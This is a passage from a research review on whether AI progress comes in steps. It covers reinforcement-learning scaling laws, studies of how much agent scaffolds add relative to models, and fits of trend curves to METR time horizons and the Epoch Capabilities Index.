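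Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the strength of Ord's evidence, because his slopes rest on a few points from one company's charts. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its budget, and that the methods and problems used in training have probably improved since. The article also cites tasks that models could not do with any amount of test-time compute until developers scaled up reinforcement learning. It estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million for the same score that December.

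These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000. They weaken Ord's argument about budgets less, because it applies even to a much more efficient method.

### Curves that level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to give reinforcement learning its own scaling law. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on similar problems that they had held back. Their formula is:

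R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for their best recipe, so the model makes 10% of its gain by a third of C_mid and 90% by three times C_mid. Most of the gain therefore comes over a ninefold increase in compute.

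When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the formula closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

They also found that recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that does better than another at a small budget can do worse at a large one. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Using a larger model also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

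These curves look very different from OpenAI's, which rose over a 10,000-fold range. One likely reason is that Khatri's team held the model and the training problems fixed on each curve, while OpenAI may have changed both between o1 and o3. If a company keeps raising the ceiling with better models, problems and recipes, many short S-curves can join into one long line. That line would reflect those improvements as well as compute.

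How fast a model seems to improve also depends on where it is on its curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which relates the results of reinforcement learning to a model's size and pretraining, notes that the slope is small near the starting score and the ceiling, and largest between them. A researcher who measured only the start or end of a run would therefore underestimate the method.

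### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

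| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is six times better on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

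Some of the base models' success could be due to lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems.

In response, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used a stricter count, in which an attempt succeeds only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. The base model still caught up by the ordinary count, but the trained model kept its lead by the stricter one, most clearly on the 2025 AIME, which came out after the base model's training data ended. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning and may have made mistakes. But Yue's hand check covered only a handful of AIME problems, so guessing remains a serious objection to the mathematics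 results. It is a much weaker objection to the programming results, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

Later experiments produced gains that are harder to explain as better search. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It also applied the shortcuts it had learned to a type of problem that its training had never required it to solve.

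Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. Qu varied how many combined examples the models saw before reinforcement learning, with these results for Qwen3-1.7B:

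| Combined examples seen first | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 64 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

With no examples combining the two operations, the model could do each operation perfectly but never chained them correctly, so it never received a reward. With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts, which contradicts the view that such training only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. With 300 examples, most of the gain was on the first attempt, much as Yue's team had found. A second model, Gemma, improved without any combined examples. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems in 64 attempts each, which was enough for it to start learning.

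Qu's results come from toy tasks, but they fit the way GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves the related result that training on final answers can fail to teach even very simple combinations of skills if the base model is poor.

Real base models differ in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same recipe for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, a late part of pretraining with extra mathematics, science and code, during which Qwen had already learned behaviors such as correcting its own mistakes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025),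 a controlled study with artificial problems, found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks with the same total compute.

This is strong evidence for compounding in the sense that later methods need earlier ones. It also suggests that the 10-fold gain from reasoning training depended on the base model. The same method might have produced almost no gain on a weaker model, and anyone who tried it too early could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

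### A level jump or a new input?

The gains from training models to reason fit a new quantity to scale better than a single step. The release of o1 looks like a step on its own, because a small amount of extra training improved results on suitable benchmarks about as much as ten times the pretraining compute. After a single step, progress should have returned to its old rate, but o3 gained further from ten times more reinforcement learning and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 needed about a third of the tokens of o3. The faster rise of capability indexes after 2024 is also consistent with a new quantity to scale.

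A new input can speed up progress for longer if companies used little of it at first. Khatri and colleagues estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1. At either level, developers had room for one tenfold increase at moderate cost, but not for many. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. If developers had kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, Epoch AI expected it to catch up with total training compute within about a year, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year.

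At 15.5 AIME points for each tenfold increase in compute, the faster growth would add about 46 points a year and the slower growth about 9. Scores on any exam would reach the maximum within a few years at the faster rate, but the same ratio applies to any measure that rises with the logarithm of compute. Gains from reinforcement learning would therefore slow to about a fifth of their earlier rate even if the method worked as well as ever. Better training recipes, harder problems and stronger base models could offset some of this slowdown by raising the ceiling on performance, and more test-time compute could add further gains for users willing to pay.

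Companies that train on the leading models' output may see something closer to a single jump in capability. Yue's team found that a small model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, which the models trained by reinforcement learning did not. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from the output of OpenAI's o3-mini, and its reinforcement learning then used less than 0.01% of the compute used in pretraining. A developer who copies can gain in one release what the leaders built up over several, so a chart of small open models could show a sharp step even though the leading models improved gradually.

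## How much do agent scaffolds add?

A reasoning model can check its arithmetic, but on its own it can't look up a fact it never learned or find out whether its program runs. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) makes this point about chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons only from its internal representations, without access to the outside world. A scaffold provides that access by running the model's commands and returning the results.

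### One run of a simple agent

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a simple loop that researchers still use, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Suppose the question is what else, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple designed the remote for. A model that only reasons may wrongly recall that Apple designed it for Apple TV, and build on the mistake. A ReAct agent proceeds like this:

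1. The model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, followed by a search command.
2. The scaffold recognises the command, searches Wikipedia and adds the result to the model's text. Apple designed the remote for a program called Front Row.
3. The model writes that it now needs to know what else controls Front Row, and searches for that name.
4. The search finds no page with that exact title but returns similar ones. The model picks the page about software.
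5. That page mentions the keyboard's function keys. The model gives this as its answer, and the scaffold ends the loop.

The model makes every decision here. The scaffold only carries out commands and passes back results.

Yao (2023) tested ReAct, a loop in which a language model reasons, acts and observes the result. With only one or two worked examples, ReAct reportedly had a higher success rate than systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the other systems were specially trained.

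The written reasoning in ReAct prompts may matter less than the method's name suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the reasoning in the ALFWorld examples with weaker or irrelevant guidance, and the models did as well or better. In that game, at least, the benefit probably came from the worked examples or from acting and seeing the results.

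### What richer scaffolds do

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the model's context, controlling the sequence of steps, carrying out actions, storing information, and checking the results. ReAct does the minimum on most of these. A richer scaffold might summarise old text when the model's context is nearly full, save working programs for reuse, or ask the model to reflect on a failed attempt before retrying.

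Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, has a more elaborate control loop. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. Anthropic's Claude Code has a simple main loop, but the model can start extra copies of itself to search a large codebase or plan the next steps.

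Some of these additions use more test-time compute. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that makes five attempts at each task and has a separate model choose among them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% to 79.4%. The gain came from the scaffold, but it required four extra attempts per task.

### The first estimates in units of compute

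In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from scaffolds and other additions to finished models, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. They took published scores for a model with an addition, then looked for a larger model without it that did no better. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the gain.

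Davidson's team used LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions, as their main example of a scaffold. It tries several next steps, runs the code, scores each branch using test results and the model's own judgement, and returns to the most promising branch. GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The team estimated that GPT-4 had used 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 10-fold.

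| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which can use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which can use a web browser | Over 13 on long answers to questions | Unchanged |
| LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | 200 times |
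| Tree of Thoughts, a search over lines of reasoning | Too little data | About 100 times |

These figures show that additions could be powerful, but they are poor estimates of what a better scaffold adds, because the baseline for LATS was a bare prompt and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than training compute. Davidson's team also compared LATS with ReAct on a question-answering test and found a gain of about 400-fold, but they had only two data points and called the result very uncertain.

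For many scaffolds, there is no estimate of how much extra training compute would give the same benefit, because a bare model could not do the task at all. One agent ran chemical experiments by sending instructions to laboratory robots. A larger language model with no way to send instructions would still have scored zero, however much compute was used to train it. Giving a model its first tools can therefore be a very large step on such tasks, while replacing one working scaffold with another may add very little.

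### A weak baseline makes scaffolds look powerful

More recent studies seem to contradict one another about whether scaffolds matter more than models, about as much, or hardly at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design, including which scaffold researchers use as a baseline.

In August 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reported one of the largest effects of scaffolds. They used data from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the accuracy and cost of agents built on 18 models. Each model was typically tested in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy, measured in log-odds. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold achieved the same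 accuracy at about a hundredth of the price.

The general-purpose scaffold makes the model act by writing Python, so the model has to write a program even to search the web. Compared with this scaffold, Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Gundlach's team point out that their results depend on this baseline, and that many of the scaffolds would look far better against a baseline with no tools.

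In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat the Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

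These findings are compatible, because Claude Code can be far better than an awkward general-purpose scaffold and no better than a good simple one. The tasks also differed. METR's may have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage, because people usually check on these products as they work, while METR's agents worked alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, though there was no user to reply.

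Specialised scaffolds may also be tuned too closely to their own benchmark. Kapoor's team had to throw out the results of one built for airline customer service because it leaked test data.

### The range of models changes the answer

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two effects on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The analysis used this formula:

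log(P / (1 − P)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

P is an agent's chance of solving a task. The pair term covers cases where a scaffold suits one model better than another, and differences between runs that the labels don't record. Bulut then calculated how much of the variation in agents' ability came from each of the first three terms.

| Results used | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
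| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 runs with enough overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company always runs its model in its own scaffold, there is no way to separate the model's effect on the scores from the scaffold's. For the middle row, Bulut kept only models that appear in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that appear with at least two models. That left only 10 of each, so the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench has more overlap, and its range is 4% to 14%.

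The model's share of the variance also depends on how different the models are. If scaffolds typically move scores by 5 points and models typically differ by 15, scaffolds account for 10% of the combined variance, since 5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.10. If the models differ by only 3 points, the same scaffolds account for 74%. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years and range from under 1% to 79% of tasks solved, so we would expect models to account for a large share.

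*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, argues that scaffolds often matter more than models when frontier models of similar ability perform long tasks. This limited claim is consistent with Bulut's figures. A company choosing among this month's best models might gain more from a better scaffold than from a different model, even though changing models explains most of the progress since 2023.

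The best scaffold also differs between models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with four attempts at each task. These are the average scores for three of the models:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.6% | 39.6% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

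MiniMax-M3 scores lower than Qwen with DeepAgents but more than 13 points higher with OpenCode. Qwen's score hardly depends on the scaffold.

### Variance of what?

*How good is your harness?* (2026) seems to contradict Bulut directly. It also analyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, but concludes that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. The results may differ partly because the two analyses use different runs, and partly because this one measures the gain from the best option while Bulut measures a share of variance.

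SWE-bench Verified shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of each scaffold and model on this benchmark and compared the best with the worst. They used a set of overlapping runs similar, but not identical, to Bulut's.

| Measure | Scaffolds | Models | Scaffolds relative to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst, from Liu and colleagues | 37.6 points | 47.9 points | 0.78 |
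| Standard deviation in log-odds, from Bulut | 0.92 | 2.26 | 0.41 |
| Variance, from Bulut | 0.85 | 5.11 | 0.17 |

The scaffold's 14% share of variance understates its practical effect, because variance squares differences and so shrinks the smaller effect relative to the larger one. If an average agent solves a task half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise its success rate to about 72%, a gain few developers would ignore. A model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%.

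The smallest published estimate of the scaffold's share of the variance in success is 0.3%, from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance and the model 2.7%. These are shares of the variance across individual attempts, most of which comes from the difficulty of the tasks and the luck of each run. Excluding those two sources, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold 9% and the particular pairing of model and scaffold 11%, which is close to Bulut's result.

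GLM-5.3's scores in this test still varied by only 0.9 points between scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7, while the weaker Inkling's varied by 7.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little to their scores.

Averages over many tasks can also hide what a scaffold does, because two scaffolds can have the same average score but solve different tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the same leaderboard as Gundlach's team but did not control for price. They found a probability of about 50% that models differed more than scaffolds in overall ability, but an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model.

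### Accuracy at a given cost

Stronger models often cost more, and prices on Kapoor's leaderboard ranged from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens. A regression that controls for price therefore probably attributes some of a strong model's advantage to its price rather than to the model itself. This may be one reason Gundlach's team found a larger role for scaffolds than Bulut, who compared success rates without regard to cost.

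In SWE-Bench Pro V2, too, the scaffold affected cost the most. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent, which has a single command-line tool, and 1.3 million in Pi, which adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower in Pi. For GLM-5.3, however, token use was about the same in all three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold can therefore halve a developer's bill with little effect on the model's benchmark score.

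Time limits can make a difference in efficiency look like a difference in ability. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a scaffold called Terminus-2 lowered its score on a revised Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task. The model could do the work in either scaffold but needed longer in Terminus-2.

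### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

The choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve, because a strong model might plan, use tools and recover from mistakes without elaborate help. SWE-bench results give this idea some support. According to Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a spread of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds.

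But the two models did not run in the same set of scaffolds, so the nine scaffolds may have included worse ones. Two scaffolds ran with both models, which allows a fairer comparison. EPAM's scaffold led SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The older GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern, since its spread across six scaffolds was only 15.6 points.

Evidence from newer models is conflicting. METR found no clear difference between running Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop and in Claude Code. On a test of whether agents follow banking rules, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a significant scaffold effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but none for its successor, V4.1-Flash. However, the difference in effect between the models tested was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

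Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea with predictions registered in advance. Five models each ran in ReAct, in a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting, and in one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions:

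| Model | Gap, all runs | Gap without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | Not compared here |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The prediction failed because, with the faulty runs removed, Opus 4.7's gap on SWE-bench was almost as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But its gap on GAIA's easier questions was only 3 points. A strong model may still benefit from a better scaffold on hard tasks, even if it needs little help on easy ones.

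Starace's experiment also has weaknesses that could inflate the gap. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the structured scaffolds may have supplied planning that a reasoning model would do anyway. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of its poor results with Opus on the harder questions.

Gaps measured in percentage points also tend to shrink near 100% because of arithmetic alone. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automated search to improve scaffolds for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for a strong hand-built one. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best agent. The weaker model gained slightly more points, but the odds of success rose by nearly a tenth in both cases.

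The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve. The gap has narrowed in some comparisons, especially where models already solve most tasks, but it was still wide in 2026 on some hard tasks.

### When models absorb the scaffold's work

One scaffold function can become unnecessary even if scaffolds as a whole remain useful. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself. Chain of thought had already gone from a special prompt to a trained behavior.

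Results from simple scaffolds are consistent with this. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks using only mini-swe-agent's command-line tool, compared with 96.6% and 96.4% in scaffolds with more tools. But Dan and colleagues didn't run older models for comparison, so their results don't show whether earlier models needed the extra tools more.

When developers build a scaffold's function into a new model, a chart of models tested in a simple loop shows a gain that users of the old scaffold already had, as with chain-of-thought prompting. If developers build in one such function after another, the chart could rise smoothly even if each function first appeared as a distinct improvement to scaffolds.

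Other functions will stay outside the model, since some program must still run its commands, store its files and limit what it can access. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now. They also speculate that companies could gain an advantage by developing a model and scaffold together. Anthropic, for example, could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. The researchers have no direct evidence that this explains Claude Code's results. If it does, testing Claude in another scaffold would also remove some of the benefit of its training, so the test could not cleanly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

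### Differences at one date are not growth over time

None of these comparisons measures how fast scaffolds are improving. Gundlach's team compare their hundredfold saving to two years of falling prices, because the price of a given level of performance typically drops about tenfold a year. But the saving is the difference between two scaffolds, so switching to the better one would produce it only once. Further savings would require even better scaffolds.

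Repeat submissions to SWE-bench come closest to showing growth. EPAM's scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions that all name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. If only the scaffold changed, its improvements added 23 percentage points. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and submissions can also differ in details such as the number of attempts allowed, so some of the gain may not have come from the scaffold.

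A proper test would cross old and new scaffolds with old and new models. Liu and colleagues call for part of this, a controlled experiment with the same scaffolds and the same models, and leave it to future work. To measure growth, researchers would also need to choose scaffolds and models from several dates. They might, for example, run models from 2023, 2024 and 2026 in the original ReAct loop, a 2024 coding scaffold and a current one. The following invented scores show two possible outcomes:

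| Model | Old scaffold | New scaffold, if new models have absorbed its functions | New scaffold, if new models make better use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| New | 60% | 65% | 85% |

Existing leaderboards mostly pair old models with old scaffolds and new models with new ones. If the first pairing scores 20% and the second 65%, those scores alone don't show how much of the 45-point rise came from the model and how much from the scaffold. If new models have absorbed the new scaffold's functions, it might add 20 points to the old model's score but only 5 to the new model's. If new models make better use of the scaffold, it might add 5 points to the old model's score and 25 to the new model's.

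The experiment would be hard to run fairly. Old models may fail in a new scaffold simply because they can't follow its format. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 43.1 in a scaffold designed for small models but 25.0 in OpenHands, a general one. Companies also withdraw old models, so researchers might have to rely on ones with published parameters. They would need to set the same limits on time and spending, choose tasks that aren't impossible for the old models or trivial for the new ones, and repeat each run several times.

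Such an experiment could also distinguish a level jump from a slope change if it included scaffolds from enough dates. If most of the gain on a fixed model came from its first simple loop and later scaffolds added little, scaffolding would look like a level jump. If each year's scaffolds kept adding about as much to the same models, scaffolding would be a continuing source of progress. Faster gains from one year to the next would suggest a slope change.

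## Does the benchmark record since 2019 show steps?

Nobody has yet tested old and new models with both old and new scaffolds, so the evidence on growth over time comes from tests of complete systems, which combined the models and scaffolds of the day. Two series cover enough years to be useful. METR's time horizons start with GPT-2 in 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI's main study of its trend starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022.

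### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, has the AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits this curve to the results:

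log(P / (1 − P)) = β(log h − log t)

P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives each agent a horizon h and a slope β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%.

The slope determines how precisely anyone can know the horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of only 1 hour. Those figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.53, with predicted success rates of 91% on ten-minute tasks and 37% on 40-hour tasks. On a curve that flat, a success rate 5 percentage points higher on the longest tasks would move the 50% horizon from 14 hours to about 20.

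A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. In March 2025, this exponential trend matched the record much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

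### How the Epoch index puts benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In their estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 at its highest setting 2.28, and GPT-5 2.65. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, those models would score 31%, 64% and 79%.

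Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not share any tests. If GPT-4 was tested on an old benchmark and a middling one, and GPT-5 on the middling one and a hard one, the middling benchmark links them. The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale stretches, so they fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit in the paper about 24 points on the index.

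The fit uses no dates or compute data, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. The frontier nevertheless rose roughly along a line, at about 0.55 units a year, or 13 public points. Capability also tracks METR's results closely. Ho and colleagues converted capability (C) to METR's time horizon in minutes with the formula horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Because the two measures agree so closely, they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, especially since both lean towards code and mathematics.

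When they allowed the trend line one change in slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just below the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration.

They had also tested the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a true doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one. If half of all periods contained a real doubling, and the method caught every one, more than a quarter of its alarms would still be false. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right.

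The date of the bend is odd, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024. One possible reason is that the two lines in this test had to meet, so the test can misdate a change that was partly a jump. Suppose the rate doubled in September and the level also jumped. The new line, extended backwards, would then cross the old one before September. With these slopes, a jump of about 0.14 units, or 3 public points, would shift the crossing to April.

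### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, allows for both kinds of change and is the most thorough test so far. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in MATH, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the MathArena collection
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

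For each measure, Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the fit chooses:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of slope |
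| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Because METR's measure is already a logarithm, the single line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

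A curve with more constants nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the Epoch index, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later ones, then repeated this after adding each later model in turn. Before seeing the results, they chose error over the following six months as the main test, a period long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the limited record. For the other measures, the forecasts started between January 2024, for time horizons, and January 2025, for WeirdML.

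On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. The curve that best fit those three gave reasoning models a separate trend. Reasoning models started above where the older trend would have reached (a level jump) and then improved about two to three times as fast (a slope change).

A single line best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike the conditions in which companies have been doing reinforcement learning. That would fit the finding that reasoning training mostly improves the skills it rewards. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope could have gone undetected.

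The split also benefits from hindsight, which the error scores don't correct for. The researchers chose their curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024 and done well. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and no particular reason to expect one.

### Why other curves fit and the cause stays open

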